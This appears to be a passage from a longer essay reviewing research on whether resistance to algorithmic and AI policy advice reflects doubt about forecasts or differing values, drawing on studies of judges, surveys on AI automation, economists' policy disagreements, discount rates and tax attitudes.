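In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges a risk score for people convicted of nonviolent felonies. A low score came with a recommendation to avoid jail or prison, but the judge made the final decision. Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that the scores affected sentences. People just on the low-risk side of the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than people just on the other side. Yet fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative to jail received one, and they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

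The judges departed from the scores most clearly for young people. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of crime, so young defendants get high scores. The scores raised the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, the rise was 15 points. Stevenson and Doleac doubt that the judges were simply making prediction errors, because American law has long treated young offenders as less to blame. They suggest that earlier studies may therefore have overestimated how often judges predict badly.

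This is plausible, but the age pattern doesn't prove it. Judges have traditionally been lenient with young people partly because many grow out of crime. A judge who spares a 19-year-old for that reason may disagree with the algorithm's forecast, while a judge who thinks the same 19-year-old less blameworthy has a different objective, yet both could impose the same sentence. Many judges also simply distrusted the score. Only half of Virginia judges in a statewide survey said they always or almost always considered it, and one remarked, "I also don't go to psychics". In the 2024 version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac call the judges' departures "suggestive of alternative objectives", which is about as much as the evidence supports.

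An omitted aim may also be a bad one. Virginia judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high risk scores than towards black defendants with the same scores. Prejudice could have affected what the judges wanted or what they predicted, and neither would be a reason to defer to them.

Judges may also want to protect themselves. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail* notes that a lenient mistake is visible, while nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have appeared for trial. This may push judges towards harshness. The article also quotes the researcher Albright's point that algorithms can supply recommendations as well as predictions. A judge who releases someone on an algorithm's advice can blame the algorithm if things go wrong. Following advice is therefore as ambiguous as rejecting it, because the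 judge may follow it without changing their beliefs about the defendant.

### How choices can reveal a mistaken forecast

Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, developed a test that can sometimes distinguish mistaken predictions from unusual priorities. Rambachan proves that if every recorded fact about a defendant may affect how much a judge minds detaining that person, then almost any pattern of decisions could come from accurate predictions. The test therefore requires a researcher to say which facts may affect the judge's priorities. The remaining facts, such as whether the defendant has missed court before, may affect only the judge's estimate of risk.

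Suppose a judge's priorities may depend only on a defendant's race and age. A judge with accurate beliefs should then apply a single risk threshold to defendants of the same race and age group, releasing those below it and detaining those above it. If these defendants are divided into smaller groups, the people released from any one group should, on average, be no riskier than the people detained from any other. This holds wherever the threshold is, and the judge may know things about each defendant that the records leave out.

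This is hard to check because someone in jail cannot miss a hearing. Rambachan compares judges instead, since New York assigns cases to them more or less at random. Suppose that out of 100 defendants with good records, a strict judge releases 60, and 6 of them miss court. A lenient judge with 100 similar defendants releases 95, and 9 miss court. Even if the other 5 would all have missed court, the total would be at most 14 out of 100. Subtracting the 6 whom the strict judge released leaves at most 8 of the 40 people that judge detained, or 20 per cent, who would have missed court.

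Now suppose the strict judge also releases some defendants of the same race and age who have bad records, and 35 per cent of them miss court. The judge's dislike of jailing people can't explain these decisions, however strong it is, because a judge willing to run a 35 per cent risk should have been willing to run a 20 per cent risk. If the assumption about priorities is right, the judge must be misjudging who is risky.

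Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, applied the test to the 25 judges who heard the most cases between 2008 and 2013, each with at least 5,000. After a correction for running many tests, 20 per cent of the judges failed when race and age could affect priorities, 24 per cent when only race could, and 32 per cent when race and the seriousness of the charge could. Allowing for more varied priorities should make the test easier to pass, so the 32 per cent figure probably reflects how the researchers grouped the cases, or chance. The judges who failed didn't distinguish enough between the safest and the riskiest defendants. The version with race and age allows for any degree of leniency towards defendants aged 25 or under, so the Virginia explanation can't account for all the failures in New York.

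A failure could still mean that the assumption about priorities is wrong. Suppose mothers of young children miss more hearings because they have no childcare, and a judge is especially reluctant to jail them. If the records don't mention children, this judge could fail the test even with accurate predictions. Rambachan and Ludwig acknowledge that a rejection depends on both the judge's beliefs and the assumed limits to the judge's priorities.

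The test also doesn't show that the other 80 per cent of judges predict well. A judge who thinks every defendant's odds of missing court are half what they really are still ranks the defendants correctly, and so makes the same decisions as a judge with accurate beliefs who is more reluctant to use jail. This uniform error is the factor k again. The test can only detect errors about some defendants relative to others, so it misses an error that is the same for all of them.

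The distinction matters for whether an algorithm should replace judges' decisions. Rambachan estimated the effect of doing so on a measure that combines missed hearings with detention. Replacing only the decisions about the safest and riskiest defendants, where the test had found mistakes, would do at least as well as the judges and up to 20 per cent better. Replacing every decision by the judges who made mistakes could do better than the judges or up to 25 per cent worse, depending on how much weight detention gets.

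### Recovering priorities from decisions

Rambachan restricts what people may care about to learn about their predictions. Inverse decision theory works in the other direction, using assumptions about people's predictions to learn what they care about. Laidlaw and Russell, in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, use the example of an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat patients for a heart attack. The doctor's loss function is a single number between 0 and 1 representing how bad it is to treat a healthy patient compared with failing to treat a sick one. The best rule is to treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least as high as that number. An observer who knows each patient's probability can therefore infer the number from the probability at which the doctor starts treating.

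The method needs many patients whose probability of having a heart attack is close to the doctor's threshold for treatment. Every doctor would treat a patient who was certainly having a heart attack, so we can't learn anything about a doctor's priorities from that decision. If patients' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, Laidlaw and Russell's formula implies that 74 decisions are enough to find the threshold to within 0.05, with 95 per cent confidence. If patients near the threshold are a tenth as common, it takes about 740.

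The method still works if the doctor ignores some of the information, such as an ECG, as long as the observer knows what is being ignored. If the observer has only a list of things the doctor might be ignoring, the method can still work under a further technical condition, but it needs many more decisions. If the observer knows only that the doctor's decisions are close to the best possible, no amount of data will identify the loss function exactly. Laidlaw and Russell also assume that the observer knows the true probabilities, which they admit is rare in practice, and that people base their decisions on expected loss.

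The method would give the wrong answer about Ruth, and nothing in her choices would reveal the error. Her choices switch neatly at 8/9, so an observer who assumed that she believed the AI would conclude that she counts the harm as eight times the benefit, when she actually weighs them equally. More data would only make the observer more confident in the wrong answer. A ministry that used this method to diagnose disguised value disagreement would have to assume that people believe the forecast, which is what is in dispute.

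### From judges to citizens

The impossibility results apply to citizens as much as to judges, but the methods for getting around them mostly don't apply to citizens. A busy New York judge makes thousands of similar decisions and works alongside other judges who see comparable defendants. A citizen gives an opinion on a few very different policies, and nobody finds out what would have happened under the ones the government rejected. Nor does anyone randomly assign the same tax reform to a more lenient country for comparison.

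It is also much harder to say what may affect a citizen's priorities than a judge's. Law and custom limit what a judge should consider, which gives Rambachan's test some basis. A citizen may care about anything, including who proposed the policy, whether it breaks a promise, and what it says about the country. If every feature of a policy may matter, any pattern of support and opposition could come from accurate beliefs. Citizens may also object to an AI having any role in the decision, while a judge who receives a risk score still makes the decision.

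The findings about judges make it less plausible that members of the public all reject AI recommendations for the same reason. Even within one narrow kind of decision, some experienced professionals probably misjudge risk, and others probably have aims that the algorithm lacks. We have no reason to expect citizens to be more uniform. But we can't use the share of judges who fail a test in New York to estimate the share of citizens whose doubts about a tax forecast come from their values.

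A ministry can learn a little more from choices if it varies the adviser and keeps the policies the same. Suppose a resident accepts road schemes when the council's engineers give them a 75 per cent chance of success (odds of 3 to 1), but accepts the same schemes from an AI only at 90 per cent (9 to 1). The resident's weights on the outcomes are the same in both cases, so they can't explain the difference. The resident either discounts the AI's odds three times as heavily as the engineers' or objects to taking advice from a machine. But the 3 to 1 threshold for the engineers is as ambiguous as Ruth's refusal. It could come from doubt about the engineers or from a strong dislike of failed road schemes, and the ministry would have to ask the resident which.

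## Whether resistance survives a better forecast

One way to find out whether someone's objection depends on doubting the forecast is to ask them to assume the forecast is right. Ruth and Sam both reject the hospital merger when the AI gives it an 80 per cent chance of working. A researcher could ask each of them, "If the chance really were 80 per cent, would you support it?" Ruth would say yes because she only doubted the figure, while Sam, who already believed it but minds the harm more, would still say no.

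If opposition disappears when people accept the forecast in this stipulation test, it came from empirical doubt, and any that remains has some other source. Researchers can also give people evidence for the forecast and ask again, instead of asking them to suppose it is right.

The test works only if the researcher asks people to assume the forecast that is in dispute. If the question had assumed a 90 per cent chance, Sam would have said yes too, because Sam's threshold is about 89 per cent, and the researcher would have counted two doubters instead of one. A favourable enough forecast can outweigh a value disagreement, which makes the disagreement look like empirical doubt.

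### Jobs people would hand over

Simon Friis and James Riley ran a test of this kind on American jobs in their 2025 paper, *Performance or Principle*, which the Harvard Business School AI Institute summarises in *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. They asked 2,357 US adults to rate a sample of occupations from a list of 940. Participants rated each occupation twice, first for AI as it was and then for an imagined AI that did the job better than people and cost less. The 23,570 ratings average ten occupations per person and about 25 ratings per occupation.

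The public supported automating 30 per cent of the occupations with current AI and 58 per cent with the better and cheaper AI. People still opposed automating another 12 per cent because they found it morally repugnant. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a blog post about the paper, lists repugnance scores on a scale from 1 to 7. Clergy scored 5.91, childcare workers 5.86, marriage and family therapists 5.64 and file clerks 2.17.

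Two other occupations on the list are closer to government. Administrative law judges and hearing officers scored 5.62, and transportation planners 2.38. People may object much less to an AI that plans bus routes than to one that rules on their benefit claim.

Friis and Riley conclude that for most occupations, resistance comes from concerns about performance that fade as AI improves, but their counts support this less clearly than they suggest. At first 70 per cent of occupations lacked public support, and 42 per cent still lacked it when the AI was assumed to be better and cheaper, so resistance persisted in about three-fifths of the occupations that had first met it. SUFE's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), a Chinese university's repost of a Harvard article, mentions bakers, sports medicine physicians and nuclear reactor operators among the jobs that people hesitated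 to automate. In the case of bakers, people may want to protect jobs or may doubt that the bread would be as good, since few can think that machine-made bread is an outrage.

These percentages also count occupations, not people. If opinion on many occupations was just short of favourable, a small change in opinion could have moved many of them into the favourable group.

The two ratings were about different machines, so the rise from 30 to 58 per cent doesn't show that anyone had doubted a forecast either. Someone who opposes automated lorries because they crash, but would welcome ones that didn't, may be right about both. The rise does show that performance matters to people, as it must if a better forecast is to persuade them. But the imagined AI was cheaper as well as better, so some of those who were won over may have been like Sam at 90 per cent.

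The survey was mostly about replacing people, whereas an AI policy adviser leaves the decision to a minister. According to the article that SUFE reposted, about 94 per cent of respondents favoured using current AI to help people work, and this rose only to about 96 per cent for better AI. People may therefore resist an AI adviser less than the figures on automation imply.

### Opponents who say that proof would not move them

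Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*. They first measured moral language in 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. AI headlines were about as moralised as those on genetically modified food and vaccines, and their moralisation rose most sharply in the weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

Because headlines are a better guide to journalists' views than to the public's, the researchers also surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, including art, legal tools, chatbots and romantic companions. Outright opponents were a minority, from 6 to 44 per cent, but most of them said their view would stay the same even if the AI proved beneficial. They also tended to say that using it would be wrong everywhere, regardless of how much it was used. An earlier version of *The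 Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* found that most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for art, companions and legal tools, but did not report this for chatbots.

The researchers then found that people with moral objections typically gave practical reasons for their opposition. An opponent might say that legal AI makes too many mistakes, and then say that fewer mistakes wouldn't change their view. This is the most direct evidence so far that people voice other objections to AI as doubts about how well it works. The practical reasons may still be sincere and correct. A person can believe both that legal AI is unreliable and that only people should judge people, and either belief might be enough for them to oppose it.

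Attitudes to the different uses were also correlated strongly enough for the researchers to explain them with a single underlying factor. They take this as a sign of a general moral feeling about AI that comes before any weighing of particular risks, but general distrust of AI companies could produce much the same pattern.

The two studies can be reconciled because they cover different groups. Friis and Riley cover everyone's hesitations, including mild ones, while Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues cover only people who had already made up their minds. Suppose that, of 100 people, 30 support some use of AI, 50 are unsure and 20 oppose it. A researcher tells them to assume that the AI outperforms people, and 30 of the unsure and 5 of the opponents become supporters. Support has risen from 30 to 65, so Friis and Riley could report that better performance wins people over. But 15 of the 20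 opponents still oppose it, so Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues could report that most opponents are immovable.

Testing the strong version of the thesis requires a different group from either of these, namely people who say they doubt the forecast behind a particular policy recommendation. Some of them will be firm opponents and others will be unsure, and the result depends heavily on the proportion of each. If nine in ten are unsure, most of the doubt could really be about the forecast, even if hardly any firm opponents ever change sides.

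### Information and experience

Giving people real information takes longer than asking them to imagine a better AI, but it is closer to what a ministry would do. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv did this. In February 2023 they invited 2,375 American workers on an online labour platform to take part, and 1,502 completed the final survey. The workers first said whether they would support using algorithms instead of officials for decisions such as where to send police patrols, whom to parole and how to allocate food stamps.

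A few days later the workers learned that either an algorithm or a member of staff had assigned them to a task. Some got a $3 task that the researchers had designed to be attractive, and others a $1 task. Everyone actually did the same work, reading eight expert comments and rating their tone. The comments were mostly about the benefits of AI for some workers, mostly about its risks for others, and about fashion for a comparison group. Four to seven days afterwards, what looked like a different employer asked the workers again for their views on AI in government.

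Having an algorithm as a boss made workers less satisfied and less diligent, but it had no detectable effect on their policy views, whether or not they got the better task. Reading the comments about benefits made workers 12 percentage points more likely to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, while reading those about risks made them 8 points less likely. Initially sceptical workers also became more favourable after reading about benefits. But the average shift across all the policies was small, and opinions on parole and restraining orders hardly changed.

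This is good evidence that many people's opposition isn't fixed, but the experiment didn't measure beliefs and priorities separately, so it doesn't show which changed. When asked which comment was most persuasive, 26 per cent of those who read about benefits chose one about accuracy, which is plainly factual. Among those who read about risks, about a quarter chose comments on racial discrimination and unfairness. Such a comment could change what someone expects an algorithm to do, or it could make fairness count for more in their decision.

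The results are also from early 2023, when only 15 per cent of participants were familiar with ChatGPT, and Republicans and Democrats held similar views on the subject. Margalit and Raviv warn that this openness may not last.

More than a third of the workers in the experiment left comments on how they had been treated, most of them after missing out on the better task. Some wrote that an algorithm couldn't know how they would perform, but workers turned down by a supposed manager called Danielle wrote much the same about her. A complaint that seems to be about the limits of algorithms may therefore be about not getting the better task.

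### When the stipulation doesn't take

A respondent who is asked to suppose the forecast is right may still doubt it. Ruth privately puts the merger's chance of success at 33 per cent. If the researcher asks her to assume 80 per cent and she moves only a third of the way, she will answer as though it were 49 per cent, which is still below her threshold of 50. The researcher will then record a value disagreement that she doesn't have.

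This mistake may be most common among the people the test is meant to diagnose. If people fit their factual beliefs to their moral views, those who dislike AI will be the least willing to accept good news about it. *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy* reports two preregistered experiments in Germany that support this. Attitudes to AI caused substantial motivated reasoning in all three policy areas studied.

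People may also take in the information and then not use it. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an AI advised participants on whether the people in images were over 21. Its "over 21" verdicts were right about 73 per cent of the time. Participants who received information about its accuracy estimated this figure at 71 per cent on average, while the others estimated it at 65 per cent. But the two groups used the AI's advice in much the same way. Values can't easily explain this, because nobody has strong moral priorities about a stranger's age in a picture. If people don't act on accuracy information even here, their failure to act on it in a political dispute is weak evidence of a value disagreement.

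A researcher can check whether people accepted the stipulated chance of success by asking them afterwards what chance they had in mind. But excluding those who didn't accept it would distort the result, because the people who remained would probably have liked AI more to begin with.

A stipulation can also change more than a respondent's view of the forecast. Myers and Everett's *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* challenges an unspoken assumption that a more intelligent AI will also be more moral. A respondent who makes that assumption and hears that an AI adviser outperforms human experts may conclude that its aims are better too. If this respondent drops their opposition, the researcher will attribute this to the forecast, although the respondent changed their mind about the AI's aims.

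### Guessing one's own future views

Both surveys ask people to predict how they would react to something that hasn't happened, and people are not very good at this. Riley says of his own results that people may be less comfortable with automation once it starts and they have more at stake. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice Over AI and What Policymakers Should Know* describes a similar gap in health advice. People rate health plans from AI as highly as plans from humans when they don't have to act on them, but are more likely to adopt the human ones.

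People may also underestimate how far their views would shift. Survey respondents can easily say "Nothing would change my mind", and some may say it to express how strongly they feel. Margalit and Raviv's sceptics shifted their views after reading a few comments, although nobody had asked them beforehand whether they would.

Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues checked their survey answers against behaviour. They invited earlier participants back, 75 days later in one case and 573 days later in another, for a task in which using AI was to their advantage. Each increase of one standard deviation in a person's earlier moralisation score was associated with a 42 per cent decrease in AI use. So the survey had measured something durable that people would give up an advantage for. But a 42 per cent decrease is well short of abstinence, so people with fairly strong moral objections presumably still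 used AI some of the time. The task also measured only people's own use of AI, not whether they would let a government follow its advice.

### Objections to the machine

Even if people fully accept the stipulation and predict their own reactions perfectly, some of the remaining opposition may be procedural, as when someone would reject an AI judge however fair and accurate it was.

A person who disagrees about tradeoffs usually has a switching value, as Tom does, even if it is a high one. The opponents in the moralisation study said that no benefit would be enough, and they opposed the use of AI itself. Their answers are therefore better evidence of procedural objections than of disagreement about priorities, and a ministry could not win them over by giving its AI system a different objective.

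Other surveys suggest that objections to the process are common. *Position* (2026), which calls for AI that mirrors human reasoning, reports that 86.6 per cent of people surveyed could imagine a situation in which they would prefer an AI system that reasoned like a human to an equally accurate one that did not. Imagining one such situation is a very low bar, and some people may have wanted human-like reasoning because they could check it for mistakes. But participants also often preferred the human-like system for specific uses.

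*What Do People Want From Algorithms?* had participants judge proposals for government algorithms that combined different features. Explanations, advance notice, a chance to be heard and human involvement made the proposals more acceptable. Accuracy mattered most when participants judged how efficient a system would be. So a ministry that advertises its AI's accuracy may convince people the system is efficient without making it more acceptable.

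### A four-way experiment

A better experiment would give people the same recommendation from a human and from an AI, and vary the forecast and the objective independently. For example, an adviser who gives average income a weight of 0.8 recommends policy A, and one who gives it a weight of 0.4 recommends policy B. Raising A's predicted effect on average income from 3 to 5 per cent changes neither recommendation, because 5 is above the first adviser's switching value and below the second's, so the researcher can change the forecast without changing the advice. The experiment would also vary whether anyone has checked the figures, which helps to identify doubt.

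| What varies | Versions | What a difference in answers would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | An AI, or a team of officials | Distrust of the AI, or a procedural objection |
| Forecast | A raises average income by 3%, or by 5% | Support that depends on the size of the effect |
| Objective | Weight of 0.8 on average income, or 0.4 | Value disagreement |
| Confirmation | The adviser's word, or an independent team's as well | Empirical doubt, or distrust |

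With two versions of each, there are 16 combinations. Suppose the adviser recommends A with a forecast of 3 per cent, and these shares of people reject the advice:

| Adviser | Adviser's word alone | Independently confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 60% | 45% |
| Officials | 50% | 40% |

Confirmation reduces opposition by 15 points for the AI and 10 for the officials, so at least that much of the opposition came from doubt or distrust that evidence could reduce. After confirmation, opposition is still 5 points higher for the AI than for the officials. That gap probably reflects objections to the procedure, although some of it could be distrust that remains after an independent check. The remaining 40 per cent reject A even when officials recommend it and outsiders have confirmed the figures.

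Those 40 per cent might have different weights, or they might still not believe the forecast. Showing the same people the recommendation for B would help distinguish the two. Tom would reject A and accept B from the same officials, which fits a difference in weights. Someone who rejects both may not want any reform, or may not believe anything a government publishes. To tell those last two possibilities apart, the researchers would also have to ask what effects each person expects.

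No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to combine all of this for policy recommendations, but several include parts of it. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 participants made forecasts about municipal tasks and then received numerical advice, which the researchers presented as coming from an AI or a human expert. This varied the adviser but gave participants no objective to disagree with. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) comes closer to varying the objective. It built three AI advisers from each participant's own values. One matched both the decision those values favoured and the reasons for it, another only the decision, and the third only the reasons. Participants then chose which to consult about everyday dilemmas, but the study had no human adviser for comparison, and the dilemmas were not about public policy.

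Chan and Kurtis (2026) registered the closest design in May, in *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*. They planned to have about 1,500 Americans choose between human and AI decisions, either in courts or in the use of weapons. The first choice assumes equal results. The AI's stated advantage then rises in steps from 1 per cent to as much as 100 per cent, separately for performance, equal treatment and cost. This measures each person's switching value directly and identifies "never-switchers", who refuse at every step. Participants can also change a $100 donation to a group that campaigns against such AI, by paying up to 75 cents. Only one randomly chosen participant's decision counts, so participants can express a view at little expected cost.

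Half the participants consider an AI that acts alone, and half consider one that a human can overrule or must authorise. If the second group has far fewer never-switchers, many of those in the first probably object to leaving the decision to a machine. But the design doesn't vary what the AI is trying to achieve, so the results would look the same whether someone refuses an AI judge because they expect it to value order over mercy or because they think only a human should pass sentence.

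## Measuring beliefs and priorities separately

In 1953 the American economist Milton Friedman argued that people who disagree about economic policy usually disagree because they predict different effects. If the same is true of AI policy advice, most doubt about its forecasts is really empirical, and better evidence should reduce it.

Researchers can test the claim by asking people separately about their forecasts and their values, then checking which answers correlate with their policy positions. This would distinguish Ruth, who doubted the forecast for the hospital merger, from Sam, who believed it but gave more weight to the harm.

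### Economists' estimates and values

Victor Fuchs found evidence against Friedman's view in a 1996 survey of 50 leading health economists. The economists largely agreed about what determines health and health spending but disagreed about health policy, and their few factual differences didn't seem to explain their disagreements about policy.

Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba (1998), in *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies*, ran a larger test on specialists at 40 leading American research universities. They received replies from 65 labour economists (a 39 per cent response rate) and 69 public-finance economists (66 per cent). The labour economists rated six policy proposals and the public-finance economists seven, with two proposals in both surveys. Opinion was badly split, and only one proposal, a 25-cent rise in the petrol tax, had three-quarters of respondents on the same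 side.

The economists also estimated the effects that seemed relevant to each proposal. For example, the labour economists estimated how a 10 per cent rise in the minimum wage would change teenage employment. Their median estimate was a fall of 1 per cent, but a quarter expected a fall of at least 3 per cent and another quarter expected no fall.

Fuchs and colleagues also asked four questions about values. The first was whether the federal government should do more or less to redistribute income, and the second was the same question supposing that redistribution did not distort the economy. The other two were whether policy should give more weight to equity or to efficiency, and to individual or to social responsibility. They combined the answers into one score running from right to left.

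They then calculated how much of the variation in economists' positions each set of answers could account for. The table shows five of the 13 results.

| Proposal | Estimates alone | Values alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the minimum wage | 3% | 51% | 51% |
| End a federal affirmative action programme | 20% | 28% | 36% |
| Expand tax-deductible retirement accounts | 18% | 19% | 31% |
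| Fund schools more from state than local taxes | 24% | 11% | 27% |
| Replace part of the payroll tax with compulsory saving | 9% | 2% | 10% |

Specialのists' estimates of job losses were almost unrelated to whether they supported a higher minimum wage. Robbins had complained that people refused to believe in these losses out of sympathy for the poor, but the belief seemed to have little effect on specialists' support. Another survey from the 1990s, by Robert Whaples, found less support among labour economists who expected larger losses, though it took no account of their values. School funding fits Friedman's view much better, because economists who thought state funding would raise test scores tended to favour it, whatever their politics.

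Averaged over all 13 results, values alone account for 26 per cent of the variation, estimates alone for 10 per cent, and both together for about a third. The remaining variation could come from effects the survey left out, or from different ideas of what Congress would do with each proposal, so it isn't evidence for or against Friedman's claim.

The survey found plenty of disagreement about values but little sign that economists bent their estimates to suit their own. If they had, their estimates and values would have been strongly correlated. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the typical correlation was only 0.18 for labour economists and 0.15 for public-finance economists. More of these correlations were statistically significant than chance would produce, so some economists may have bent their estimates a little.

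### When a value question contains a forecast

*Why Do Economists Disagree About Policy?* (Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba, 1997), an earlier version of the study, conceded that the answers to its value questions could also be called "meta" or "non-specific" policy preferences. For example, an economist who cares a great deal about the poor but thinks that redistribution destroys a lot of output might say that the government should redistribute less. The survey would record a right-wing value, although the answer comes from a prediction about output.

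Fuchs and colleagues were not persuaded by this objection, but they could not think of a test that would rule it out. They pointed out that the typical correlation between answers to the value questions was 0.71, while correlations between opinions on different policies were much weaker, typically 0.39 among labour economists and 0.20 among public-finance economists. So the value answers were probably more than a summary of people's views on particular policies.

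Their results suggest that the objection is at least partly right. When the question assumed that redistribution would not distort the economy, support for it rose by an average of 12 points out of 100 among labour economists and 16 among public-finance economists. So answers to the original question must have partly reflected beliefs about how much redistribution distorts the economy. The question also asked for more or less redistribution "compared with the present", so two economists with identical weights could answer differently if they disagreed about how much the government already redistributed.

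The overlap would inflate the link most for proposals about redistribution. Someone who wants the government to redistribute more has nearly said that it should raise welfare benefits. Values alone account for almost half the variation on that proposal. But values about redistribution ought to matter most for redistributive policies anyway, so this pattern doesn't show how much of the link is artificial.

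Misunderstandings could also have made the estimates look less important than they were. A question about how much wealth the richest 1 per cent own was ambiguous, because some economists might count pensions and others might not. If half the variation in recorded estimates came from such misreadings, a true correlation of 0.40 between estimates and positions would appear as 0.28. The value score combined four answers, so misreading any one question would have affected it less.

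### A discount rate in parts

Economists can separate facts from ethics more precisely when they set a social discount rate, which governments use to compare benefits that arrive at different times. The choice of rate matters greatly for slow problems such as climate change. A benefit of £100 a century from now is worth about £25 today at the 1.4 per cent rate that the economist Nicholas Stern used in his 2007 review, but only about £1.20 at the 4.5 per cent that William Nordhaus used.

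A standard formula, the simple Ramsey rule, builds the rate from three numbers:

discount rate = δ + η × g

The first, δ, is how much less a person's wellbeing counts merely because they live later. The second, η, which the Treasury sets at 1.0, is how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. Both are mainly ethical choices, though some economists estimate η from people's behaviour. The third, g, is a forecast of how fast consumption per person will grow.

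If δ is 0, η is 1 and growth is 2 per cent, the rate is 2 per cent. An economist who proposes 4 per cent might have set δ at 2 per cent or might expect growth of 4 per cent, and we can't tell which from the proposal alone.

Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting Disentangled*, therefore asked experts for each part as well as the overall rate. In 2014 they got figures from 185 people who had published on the subject. The recommended rates ranged from 0 to 10 per cent and averaged 2.3 per cent. Growth forecasts averaged 1.7 per cent. The experts disagreed more about δ, which averaged 1.1 per cent. The most common answer was zero, which reflects the view that a person's date of birth should make no difference, but one expert answered 8 per cent.

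They also asked the experts how much weight governments should give to justice between generations and how much to forecasts of financial returns. The average answer was about 62 per cent for justice and 38 for returns. This average is a recommendation for how to set the rate, so it doesn't show how much of the experts' disagreement is ethical.

The links between the parts and the overall rate are more informative. On average, an expert whose δ was one percentage point higher recommended a rate 0.34 points higher, and an expert whose interest rate forecast was one point higher recommended a rate 0.52 points higher. An expert who relied entirely on justice recommended a rate about 2 points lower than one who relied entirely on financial returns.

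These figures aren't directly comparable, because experts vary more on some questions than on others. Multiplying each figure by one standard deviation, the typical spread of answers to that question, gives a difference of about 0.5 points for δ, 0.7 for the interest rate forecast and 0.6 for the weight on justice. By this rough measure, neither factual nor ethical disagreement has a much larger effect than the other.

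Only 36 experts recommended the rate that the formula produces from their own answers. Many said they had also considered uncertainty about growth, the increasing scarcity of natural goods, or ethical principles that the formula omits. So the formula, although designed to separate forecasts from ethics, left out much of what shaped these experts' advice.

They could still agree on a policy more easily than on the judgments behind it. Seventy-seven per cent found a rate of 2 per cent acceptable, and 92 per cent would accept some rate between 1 and 3 per cent. A government could adopt 2 per cent without first settling how much the wellbeing of future people should count.

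### Fairness and efficiency in views on tax

*Understanding Tax Policy* (Stantcheva, 2021) studied the public rather than experts. It used two large surveys of representative American samples, one on income tax and the other on the estate tax, a tax on what people leave when they die.

Democrats and Republicans differed widely on fairness. In the income tax survey, 92 per cent of Democrats and 42 per cent of Republicans thought wealth should be more evenly distributed. Ten per cent of Democrats thought people with high incomes were entitled to keep a very large share of their income, compared with 55 per cent of Republicans. The gap was smaller on economic effects, with 23 per cent of Democrats and 37 per cent of Republicans believing that a higher estate tax would hurt the economy.

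Stantcheva then put the different kinds of belief into one statistical model to see which best accounted for support for progressive taxes. Support was most strongly linked to views about fairness and the benefits of redistribution, trust in government, and views of government's proper role. A belief that taxes hurt the economy also reduced support, but less. The same factors best explained the gap between the parties.

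The parties also disagreed sharply about one important forecast, which complicates the apparent evidence against Friedman. Sixty per cent of Republicans, but only 10 per cent of Democrats, believed that cutting taxes on wealthy people and corporations would do more to reduce income differences than raising those taxes. That 50-point gap is as wide as the one over the distribution of wealth. A Republican who holds this belief could share a Democrat's wish for more equality and oppose the Democrat's tax for that reason.

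Some factors that Stantcheva counts as social preferences or views of government also involve predictions. Someone who calls inequality a serious problem may expect it to cause crime, and someone who distrusts the government may expect it to waste money.

Stantcheva also ran an experiment that doesn't depend on such classifications. Some respondents watched a video about who gains and loses from the tax, others one about its economic costs, and others one covering both. The videos explained how the tax works without recommending a policy.

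The video about costs greatly changed people's forecasts. In the estate tax survey, about half of those who saw no video thought a higher tax would make wealthy people work less. The video raised this share by 26 percentage points. Yet it had no effect on support for either tax, which suggests that many people's positions did not depend on the economic costs.

The other two videos, including the one that also explained the costs, raised support for progressive taxes. Who gains and loses from a tax is a factual question, so this experiment shows that people's views on tax do respond to forecasts about the effects they care about, as Tom's would to a better estimate for the poorest fifth. The video on gains and losses may also have changed viewers' priorities, since it made people in the income tax survey 10 points more likely to call inequality a serious issue.

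### Sorting the premises in a debate

The results so far mostly suggest that values matter more than Friedman thought. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, found the opposite in arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman Podcast, an American series of long interviews. They used language models to analyse nearly 500 episodes, released between 2018 and March 2026.

The models summarised what each guest had said about AI's risks and effects. They then broke each argument into a conclusion and its premises, and sorted the premises into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and evaluations. For example, "Superintelligence will emerge gradually" is a forecast, and "real human interaction is preferable" is an evaluation. The models also supplied any premise that an argument needed but the guest hadn't stated. Two models worked independently at each step, and a third compared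 their results and made the final decision.

Next, the models paired optimistic and pessimistic conclusions by different guests on the same subject and checked whether one person could hold both. If not, they looked for the premises that clashed. They counted a clash as a root disagreement if settling the other clashes would not resolve it.

Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the dangers are manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, both treat human extinction as unacceptable. In the models' analysis, the two disagree because they have different views on whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AI systems could contain rogue ones, and whether the history of countermeasures to new technology is any guide when a mistake might be final.

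Guests often left their values unstated. The models had to supply 42.5 per cent of the evaluative premises, the highest share for any type of premise, compared with about 5 per cent of the forecasts. Yet evaluations made up only 11.1 per cent of root disagreements about existential risk and 6.7 per cent of those about jobs. Forecasts and causal claims together made up about two-thirds of the root disagreements about existential risk and 86 per cent of those about jobs.

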